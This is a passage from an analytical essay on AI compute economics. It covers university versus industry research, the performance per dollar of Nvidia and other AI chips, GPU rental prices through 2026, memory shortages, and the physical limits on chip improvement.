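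More recent writers extend the argument beyond conference papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) holds that universities are no longer the driving force in AI technology, and adds companies' large private databases to the causes. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that companies will continue to dominate frontier research as they build more data centres. The weakest step in this argument is the inference that universities gain less because their share is smaller. Their share of large models could fall by every measure, and they could still learn far more from their own, cheaper experiments than they could ten years ago.

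### The case that the gain spreads

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects falling computing prices to stop a few big companies from controlling AI. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. Small computers running open-source software would then do what large data centres do now. His predicted decline is somewhat faster than Epoch AI's recent estimate for chips, which would bring $500 billion down to about $68 billion in five years.

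The cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to figures from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPUs for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better model in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for $73. Lower rental prices explain little of the drop, since an hour on one chip went from $8 to about $3. Faster chips and better methods cut the number of chip-hours by a factor of 220.

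In 2019, $43,000 bought a research group one model of this kind. It now buys almost 600, so the group can change one factor at a time and see its effect. But if costs keep falling 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a $100 million training run will still take about seven and a half years to fall to $100,000.

Open-weight models let universities use new models sooner, because a university that downloads one pays to run or adapt it, while the company pays for training. Cheap access to private models similarly helps people who only need the models' outputs.

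Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that small budgets will nearly catch up. Each addition of compute improves a model less than the one before, so in their analysis even a company that scales exponentially faster than everyone else ends up with little advantage. In slides of the same title, Neil Thompson concludes that within a few years a model built on $1,000 a year will improve as fast as the most advanced ones, and then faster. Much depends on how one scores the models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that a gap in benchmark accuracy has to close eventually because no model can score above 100 percent, but some measures of ability have no such ceiling.

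Even if models do converge, that determines only what can be done on a small budget, and companies could still employ most of the researchers and collect most of the revenue. University researchers also compete on novelty, and reproducing a seven-year-old result rarely counts as new, even if the cheap model is useful for experiments.

The faster route, through companies' published work, depends on their willingness to keep publishing. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that companies are pulling back. It says Meta had announced drastic cuts to its fundamental research unit, while DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and was holding some papers back for six months. When a company keeps a method secret, cheaper chips help others only by making it less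 expensive to rediscover.

### The case for a division of labour

In 2023, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues asked a group of researchers, "Are academics screwed?" for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*. Kyunghyun Cho, who works at New York University and in drug discovery at Genentech, answered only "No." Andrew Gordon Wilson, also at New York University, described the roles of companies and universities as mostly complementary. He gave the example of a network that studies molecules. A molecule has no natural "up", so the network should respect rotational symmetry, and building this in takes mathematics more than scale. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam would leave the engineering of very large systems to companies, but he thinks universities are the best place to apply AI to science because they bring physicists, chemists and biologists together with machine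 learning researchers.

People in companies make similar arguments. Alex Smola of the startup Boson AI told Goldblum and colleagues that academics can take risks and ask questions about explanation that are difficult to pursue in industry. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the largest models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he recommends that academics and independent researchers study how models work internally, since much of this research needs little compute.

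Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University compared the race to build the largest models to the history of web search. Universities did the most exciting work on search before Google existed, then fell far behind, and academics moved on to other subjects, including neural networks. By this reasoning, it would be no disaster if universities also fell behind in building the largest models. The comparison is less reassuring now that so many other fields use deep learning, because researchers who change subjects may face the same shortage of compute.

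*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a master's dissertation at University College London, draws on interviews with 12 machine learning researchers in universities and companies. Work found them through recommendations and warns that they do not represent the field. A third of them already associated companies with applications and universities with theory. One said that companies were "not nearly as concerned with understanding things". A company researcher disagreed and enjoyed working out why a method had succeeded. Another thought universities should take on big ideas with no obvious financial motive, but interviewees also recognised that such work is hard to fund.

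Even then, companies influenced what universities did. One academic complained about reviewers who wanted to reject papers for lacking experiments on Atari video games, a test that DeepMind had made popular. Most interviewees weren't worried about colleagues leaving for industry, because they expected corporate interest to fade and many of those who left to come back. Instead, moves from universities to industry sped up from about 2017, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

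*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) surveyed the research literature and found that universities concentrate on efficiency, robustness and theory, while companies work more on deploying large systems. It describes these specialisms as complementary. But a laboratory might study efficiency because that is the best problem available or because the laboratory can't afford to study anything else, and a survey of topics doesn't show which. The division is reasonable only if universities would choose much the same work with more compute.

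Almost everyone leaves training people to universities, but that also takes compute. Stanford HAI says universities lack the compute, data and software engineers to train enough experts in developing large models. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) found that some professors who had once spent a day a week at a company were now spending half their time there, or even four days out of five. Partnerships gave academics real problems, data and skilled engineers, but a student's degree could come to depend on staying on good terms with a company.

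The most serious objection is that if only companies can build the most capable systems, outsiders may be unable to test what the companies claim about them. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* warns that a field without senior academics and hardware stops producing AI that anyone outside a company can examine and reproduce. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that universities are already "essentially unable to access state-of-the-art systems" built on their own research.

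The price of compute matters more for some kinds of checks on a model than for others. Testing a model's answers takes only permission to use it, and studying its internal calculations takes access to its parameters, so neither requires building the model. Finding out why training led to a certain behaviour can take many new training runs, whose cost depends directly on the price of compute.

Checking scaling laws has sometimes taken a lot of compute and sometimes very little. It took a company with DeepMind's chips to train Chinchilla and overturn Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. Outsiders found the error in DeepMind's formula with almost no compute, but only because DeepMind had published the chart they worked from.

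## Whether computing is still getting cheaper

Buying computing became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025. Renting it also became cheaper until late 2025, but then became considerably more expensive during 2026. So the answer depends on whether someone plans to buy or rent chips and, for renters, on how long they are willing to commit.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, the computing speed a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years, or grew about 32 percent a year. Cotra assumed the same pace for the years after 2025. For the 26 models that machine learning researchers typically used, it doubled about every two years, although with so few chips the true figure could be between a year and a half and three years. These trends measure speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so they understate the gain for developers who train neural networks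 with numbers of fewer bits.

A list of models also gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that filled data centres. The 2026 series from Epoch AI avoids this by weighting each chip by its sales. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates:

performance per dollar = Σ (top speed × bits × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 AI chips. The formula multiplies a chip's speed by "bits", the length of the numbers the chip works on, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't improve a chip's result. This removes one source of Cotra's disagreement with Lohn and Musser over precision.

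Buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2025. More than half went on the GB300, part of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation in the series. It gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price. The GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, took another quarter of the money and gave 1.76 times as much. The average, weighted by spending, was about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, up from about 0.9 times at the start of 2023, so a dollar bought roughly two and a half times as much performance by the end of 2025.

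A trend line through all twelve quarters shows performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. But growth was only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money was spent on H100s. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced H100s. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

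Individual chips did not get much cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 8 percent more each year. Almost all of the improvement came from switching to a new generation of chips. Progress therefore appears to have nearly stopped if prices are measured between generations, but faster than ever if the period includes the arrival of Blackwell.

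A longer comparison gives some reason to think that 49 percent is not just a burst. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also a gain of about 49 percent a year.

The series has limits that matter for budgeting. It uses the top speed on each chip's specification sheet, but real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. It uses a single estimated price for every chip except the H100, so it misses later price changes for the others. It counts only the chip or the module that holds it, leaving out the rest of the server, and it counts chips when a company sells them, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

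The series ends in December 2025, just before sharp increases in memory prices reached server buyers. It is good evidence that computing got cheaper to buy until then, but it cannot show whether the trend continued in 2026.

### Nvidia's price and Google's cost

In the series, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gives more than four times as much. Yet the two chips accounted for only about 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

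Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI had to price the chips. Nvidia sells chips to other companies, so the series uses what those companies pay, including Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and did not sell them directly during these years, so the series uses the cost of buying the chips from their manufacturing partners. That cost includes the partners' profit, which is typically smaller than Nvidia's, but no profit for Google or Amazon.

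A seller's margin could eliminate this gap. Performance that costs Google $100 in TPU v6e chips would cost about $252 in GB300s. If Google sold the TPUs for $252, it would earn a gross margin of 60 percent and the buyer would save nothing compared with buying from Nvidia. For Trainium2, a margin of 47 percent would eliminate the saving. Customers who rent these chips through Google's or Amazon's cloud also pay a margin, which the series does not include.

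The sixfold figure therefore does not apply to a company that has to pay Nvidia's price. Such a company can expect about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, before paying for the rest of the server. Nvidia's customers pay more for each operation than Google does, but their costs have fallen at least as fast. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose about 2.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than for all chips together.

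Chinese buyers have gotten much less computing for their money. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. It gave about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100, though prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain.

Competition could further lower prices for Nvidia's customers, even without better technology, by forcing Nvidia to accept a smaller margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. The data do not yet include those sales, and how much they help will depend on what Google and Broadcom charge.

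### Rents from 2023 to 2026

Customers can rent chips from hyperscale clouds, such as Amazon's and Google's, or from neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time, while contract customers agree to pay for months or years. A spot price usually means the current price for immediate use, though Amazon also uses "spot" for capacity it can take back.

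SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for the H100. The index combines a survey of contract prices with current prices from many clouds, giving more weight to the hyperscale ones. The right-hand column shows the midpoint of the survey's range for one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
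| First half of 2023 | – | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.40 |

Both measures fell for about two years. By October 2025, the composite was 57 percent below its level in late 2023, and contracts cost 44 percent less than in early 2023. The price of a one-year contract then rose almost 40 percent in five months, although most of the industry had expected H100 rents to drop further once the more efficient Blackwell chips became widely available.

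Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, swung more sharply. An index that the investor Tunguz follows, from the GPU price tracker Ornn, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. According to 许 (2026), in *另类数据拉响警报*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the index reached $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June. That was a drop of more than 30 percent in three weeks, but it left the index well above its early March level.

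The fall did not last. The B200's spot rent was 28 percent higher in November than in May, 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported, citing Silicon Data, a startup that sells GPU market data. Over the same period, rents rose 22 percent on 12-month contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts. The smaller rise on longer contracts may mean that customers expected the shortage to ease. Rents for older chips such as the H100 and the A100 rose much less than the B200's.

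### Why the indexes disagree

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 was flat while its own contract survey rose sharply. The composite depends heavily on clouds' posted prices, which rarely change. When demand rises, a provider of on-demand chips usually keeps its price the same and lets its spare chips run out. By February, on-demand H100s were sold out, so new customers could not get one at the posted price. The composite is also steadier because its rules exclude implausible jumps and carry a provider's last price forward for a while when new data are missing.

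Contract prices responded sooner because buyers and sellers negotiate each deal. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the rental market consists of contracts of six months or longer, whose prices are rarely public. For its index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual transactions. The firm has a commercial interest in this market because it sells the data and arranges some rentals, but its contract survey is still the better guide to what a customer would have had to pay that spring.

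Advertised and actual prices also differ. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median was 29 percent higher.

The length of the commitment makes a bigger difference than either of these. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what data-centre companies earn each year from a megawatt of capacity. These amounts can be converted into hourly rents using SemiAnalysis's estimate that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt. The hourly figures are rough because the contracts cover different equipment and services.

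| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough rent per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months, CoreWeave | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years, IREN | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| Five years, Nvidia renting from IREN | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| Five years, Nscale's average | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Five years, Microsoft renting from IREN | $9.7 million | $2.30 |
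| Cost of building, spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

A customer who needs chips for a few months may therefore pay two to four times as much per hour as one who commits to five years. The cheapest long contract is priced close to the cost of construction, while a short contract can recover most of that cost in a single year. These differences can explain why one observer puts a Blackwell chip at under $3 an hour and another at more than $9, and both can be right.

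However, long contracts aren't always cheaper. When Silicon Data launched a service called the GPU Forward Curve in April 2026, its figures showed some companies paying more than the on-demand rate to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). The curve shows expected future prices, calculated from the prices of contracts of different lengths. In a simplified example, if a one-year contract costs $4 an hour and a two-year contract costs $3.50, the second year must cost $3 for the two years to average $3.50. That $3 is the implied forward rate, an estimate of what customers expect to pay a year from now.

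On-demand rents at neoclouds for the A100, H100 and B200 rose 15 to 20 percent in the first part of 2026, so customers who had postponed renting in the hope of a lower price ended up paying more. While rents were falling in 2025, many people thought they would keep falling forever, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*.

The GPU rental market still has no generally accepted price. On 1 December 2026, S&P Global's Platts service, which publishes reference prices for oil and other commodities, began daily assessments of GPU rents in the United States. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, explains that the 16 assessments cover four Nvidia chips, each with an on-demand price and a price for service that the provider may interrupt, quoted both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. The assessments can settle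 disagreements about price only if clouds, customers and traders use them.

### What a given speed costs to rent

A newer chip can rent for more per hour and still make computing cheaper, because it does more in that hour. Epoch AI's figures imply that the H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 times that speed. If both chips achieve the same share of their top speed, computing on the B200 is cheaper as long as its rent is less than 2.25 times the H100's.

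The table compares their rents at several points in 2026. Ornn's figures are for the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same top speed. The B200's autumn price is the implied rental price for the week to 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column is the B200's rent divided by 2.25, which gives the price of an H100's worth of speed.

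| Date and measure | H100 or H200, per hour | B200, per hour | B200, per H100's worth of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March, Ornn | $2.03 | $2.31 | $1.03 |
| Spring, composite of clouds | $2.82 | $3.68 | $1.64 |
| April, Ornn | $3.15 | $4.95 | $2.20 |
| Autumn, neocloud deals (H100) and implied price (B200) | $2.74 | $9.52 | $4.23 |

In early March, the price per operation on a rented B200 was half that on a rented H200. Six weeks later, it had risen by 55 percent on the H200 and more than doubled on the B200. By autumn the B200's advantage seems to have gone. The autumn row is the least reliable, because it compares an October price for the H100 with a November price for the B200 from a different index. Using the advertised H100 price of $3.53 instead, the B200 would still be about 20 percent more expensive per operation. With either H100 price, neither chip was close to the $1.03 of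 early March.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 31 million chip-hours on B200s averaging 40 percent of their top speed. That would have cost $71 million at Ornn's price in early March and $153 million in April. At the late-November price, it would have cost $294 million. For a run this large, a developer would normally sign a contract rather than pay these prices. On one-year contracts for H100s, the same run would have cost about $118 million in October 2025 and $163 million in March 2026.

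Renting computing power therefore became more expensive in 2026, by an amount that depends on the chip and the contract, but prices stayed below those of 2023. In the second half of 2023, the composite price of an H100 was $6.62 an hour, about 56 percent more than the same speed cost on a B200 in late November 2026. Companies that had already signed long contracts avoided most of the increase. Microsoft's five-year deal with IREN implies a price of roughly $2.30 an hour for a Blackwell chip, which works out to about $1 an hour for the same speed as an H100.

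Rising rents also made buying a chip more attractive for anyone with enough work to keep it busy. At $1.70 an hour, continuous rent adds up to the $26,000 price of an H100 in 21 months. At $2.35, it reaches that price in 15 months. The true break-even periods are longer because an owner also has to pay for the server, electricity and building.

### Why rents rose

Demand grew faster than companies could install chips. SemiAnalysis considers AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long, multi-step tasks, the main reason. An agent can generate far more tokens than a chatbot answering a person's questions, and several agents often work at once. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which sells a widely used coding agent, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later. Image and video generators, the popularity of open-weight models and large sums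 raised by AI startups also added to demand.

Tunguz points out that B200 price jumps coincided with or followed every major model release since September 2025. He suggests that some new models need the larger memory of Blackwell chips, which would explain why the B200's price rose so far above the H200's. But companies now release models so often that almost any price jump will come soon after a release, so the timing alone is weak evidence that releases cause the jumps.

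Memory also became much more expensive. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. This memory takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply of memory for every other kind of computer. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year before. In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said memory prices had increased six to seven times and warned that buyers might not get supplies even at that price (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*).

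The owners of existing H100s had bought their memory years earlier, so higher memory costs raised rents indirectly, by limiting the supply of new chips. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected return no longer justified the expense. The chips they would have installed never reached the rental market, which pushed up rents for the chips already there.

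By spring, chips were so scarce that customers who had them on demand refused to give them up. Some customers sublet part of what they had rented, and others paid $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. AI laboratories renewed their H100 contracts, sometimes at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, so fewer chips returned to the market than normal. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Cloud companies expected prices to rise further and hurried to secure more hardware, which made the shortage worse.

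Memory will probably keep adding to the cost of new chips for a while. The research firm TrendForce expects the price of high-bandwidth memory to rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027, an increase of 122 percent (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The memory in a chip with 288 gigabytes would then cost about $8,500 instead of $3,850. If the chip had cost $40,000 and its maker passed on only the extra cost, its price would rise by 12 percent. That would slow the growth in performance per dollar but would not cancel a gain of 49 percent a year. The effect will be larger if makers and server companies add their own margins to the extra cost, as server companies did in early 2026.

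Much of the increase in memory prices is profit, and physical limits on chips had little to do with it, so competition could eventually reverse it. Micron, one of the main memory makers, reported a gross margin of 87 percent, which means that memory it sold for $100 had cost about $13 to make. At a margin of 50 percent, the same memory would sell for about $26. But memory makers need spare capacity to compete on price, and Micron's first new factory in Idaho will not start processing wafers until about mid-2027.

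### The first signs of loosening

In late November 2026, reports began to appear that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, the outlet cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Customers had rushed to reserve chips while prices were rising, so some may have reserved too many.

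The most specific evidence concerns SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres in Memphis and elsewhere. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic handed some chips back. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, and Parekh expects new restrictions on these companies to free more capacity for American laboratories in the short term.

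Supply can return so quickly because some large customers can cancel their contracts early. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related hardware, 许 reports. That is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, a very high price for a contract of almost three years. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, Google and Anthropic can both end their deals with SpaceX at 90 days' notice after an initial period. The high price partly pays for the right to cancel, and a customer who cancels can put tens of thousands of chips back on the market within a few months.

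Other figures from the same weeks are mixed. In the week to 28 November, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while that of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes. Rents for the H100 and H200 rose. The premium for a B300 over a B200 shrank from about 27 percent to 14 percent in one week, which would make sense if the new supply was mostly the newest chips.

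Figures on demand are just as mixed. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens, grew 79 percent from October to November. But the average price per token fell 39 percent, so spending rose only 8 percent, after rising 40 percent the month before. More tokens normally require more chips, which would help keep chip rents up. But if customers were moving to smaller models that need less computation per token, the number of chips they needed would have grown much more slowly than 79 percent.

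Silicon Data's 28 percent increase since May is consistent with the reports of loosening, because it compares monthly prices half a year apart and could easily miss a decline that began in late November. SpaceX's discount does not prove that the whole market has turned. Even after the cut, its price of $11 an hour was nearly five times what Ornn had recorded for a B200 in early March. June's fall of 30 percent also looked like a turning point, but rents were higher again by November.

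## Whether physical and manufacturing limits will stop the decline

Physical limits are unlikely to stop computing from getting cheaper before the 2030s, but the decline in cost will probably slow before then. Since 2022, Nvidia's chips have become faster at 16-bit arithmetic only because they contain more transistors. The rest of their speed gain came from calculating with shorter numbers, which developers cannot shorten much further.

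### Where the speed came from

A chip's top speed depends on how many arithmetic circuits it contains and how often each one performs a calculation. For decades, manufacturers fitted in more circuits mainly by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit. They can still do this, but the gains are getting smaller. Nvidia makes Blackwell on a "4-nanometre" process and its successor, Rubin, on a "3-nanometre" one, though these names are not actual measurements. Moving from the first to the second fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into a square millimetre. The manufacturer TSMC advertises an increase of only about 15 percent for its next process, 2-nanometre.

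Specialised circuits gave a larger gain. Most of the computing time in neural networks goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition. An ordinary processor core fetches the instructions and inputs for these operations one after another. In 2017, Nvidia built units into its V100 chip that do all 64 with a single instruction and read only 32 numbers.

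The table shows what followed. Speeds are top speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Transistors, billions | 16-bit speed | 16-bit speed per billion transistors | Speed in shortest format | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15 | 21 | 1.4 | 21 (16-bit) | 0.7 |
| V100 (2017) | 21 | 125 | 5.9 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 54 | 312 | 5.8 | 312 (16-bit) | 1.6 |
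| H100 (2022) | 80 | 989 | 12.4 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.4 |
| GB200 (2024) | 208 | 2,500 | 12.0 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 8.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 4,000 | 11.9 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2 |

The figures are from Nvidia's specifications, except Rubin's transistor count, which is from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). That article gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50,000, five times Blackwell's, but Nvidia's specifications mark this as a "sparse" figure, which a chip reaches only when it can skip some multiplications. Without skipping, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell.

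Between the P100 and the H100, 16-bit speed per transistor rose about ninefold, and it has not risen since. Part of that rise came from adding matrix units, a gain Nvidia cannot repeat, though it might trim the circuits around them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the minimum, but much of the excess is memory and control circuitry that a working chip needs.

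Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, just as it takes less work by hand. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 small products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. Halving the number of bits can therefore make room for up to four times as many multipliers, and it halves the data that the chip has to move. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit. Each halving gives a one-time gain, and developers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. They can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

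In Epoch AI's series, the GB300 has 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. The series adjusts for the number of bits, but this offsets only a fourfold speedup from 16 bits to 4, and the GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 offers only about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the older GB200's 1.76 times.

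Nvidia also makes each package larger. A lithography machine can print a single piece of silicon, or die, only up to about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia joins several. Rubin has two dies of the maximum size, according to Wccftech. Lockwood notes that the original plan for Rubin Ultra, due in late 2027, had four dies and twice Rubin's speed, so each die would be no faster. Nvidia can keep enlarging packages as long as it can power and cool them, but twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much, so larger packages do little to improve price-performance.

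Faster links let a group of chips run closer to its top speed, because the chips spend less time waiting for one another's results. A Blackwell chip exchanges data with the others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes per second, and a Rubin chip does so at 3. Engineers can probably make a few more increases like this. The benefit shrinks as the waiting time approaches zero, because faster links don't raise the chips' top speed.

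### Heat, silicon prices and memory

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by 30 percent, it can switch 40 percent faster and still take up half the area and use half the power, so a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before.

This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended because lower voltages made transistors leak too much current when switched off. At a constant voltage and clock speed, the same shrink doubles the number of transistors in a given area but cuts each one's power by only about 30 percent, so the area gives off 40 percent more heat. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations computers perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards.

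Their figures also show why leakage matters. If the H100's 80 billion transistors each leaked at a rate that researchers have reported for individual transistors, they would consume 520 watts without calculating anything, about three-quarters of the chip's 700-watt limit. Designers keep actual leakage far lower. In a 2014 measurement, it accounted for less than 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

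Nvidia has so far kept building faster chips, but their heat has made them harder to house in data centres. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the power use of each Rubin GPU at about 1.8 kilowatts, although the site is a weak source. If that is right, Rubin uses 2.6 times as much power as the H100, with 4.2 times as many transistors. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the data centre.

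The cost of a transistor has also stopped falling reliably. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade press reports in 2025 put a finished wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre process and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre process. At those prices, a buyer would pay 50 percent more for about 15 percent more transistors, so each transistor would cost roughly 30 percent more. A chip designer might still choose the newer process because its transistors use less power.

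For now, wafer prices hardly affect the price of an AI chip. A $20,000 wafer holds about 60 dies of the maximum size, so each die costs around $330 if none are defective. Even if half were defective, the two dies in a GB300 would cost about $1,300, while Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300. Most of that price covers memory, packaging, development and profit. A smaller profit margin could therefore lower prices more than cheaper transistors could, though only until the margin is gone.

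Buyers have not gained much from cheaper transistors in the past decade either. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and has 13.6 times as many transistors, so a dollar buys about 2.5 times as many. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold, mostly because each transistor does about 15 times as much work. These prices include Nvidia's profit and the GB300's much larger memory, so the cost of manufacturing each transistor may have fallen by more.

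Memory is a more immediate limit. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while reading a single bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so a chip wastes most of its energy unless it reuses each number many times.

Memory speed has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. At top speed in its shortest number format, the P100 performed 58 operations in the time it took to read one number from memory. The H100 performed about 590, and Rubin performs about 910. Training can usually reuse numbers often enough to keep the chip busy, because it applies the same parameters to a large batch of text. This is harder when running a model. Each parameter takes part in two operations per token, so a Rubin chip would have to process about 450 tokens at once, usually from different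 users, to keep its 4-bit circuits busy.

Memory has fallen behind computing speed mainly because chips now use fewer bits per number. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap narrowed from about 630 operations per number read from memory on the GB200 to about 420 on Rubin. But PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had cut Rubin's official memory speed from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and the speed of links between chips from 3.6 to 3, while leaving the computing speed unchanged. In an eight-GPU version, total memory speed fell by 26 percent. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) also reported the change.

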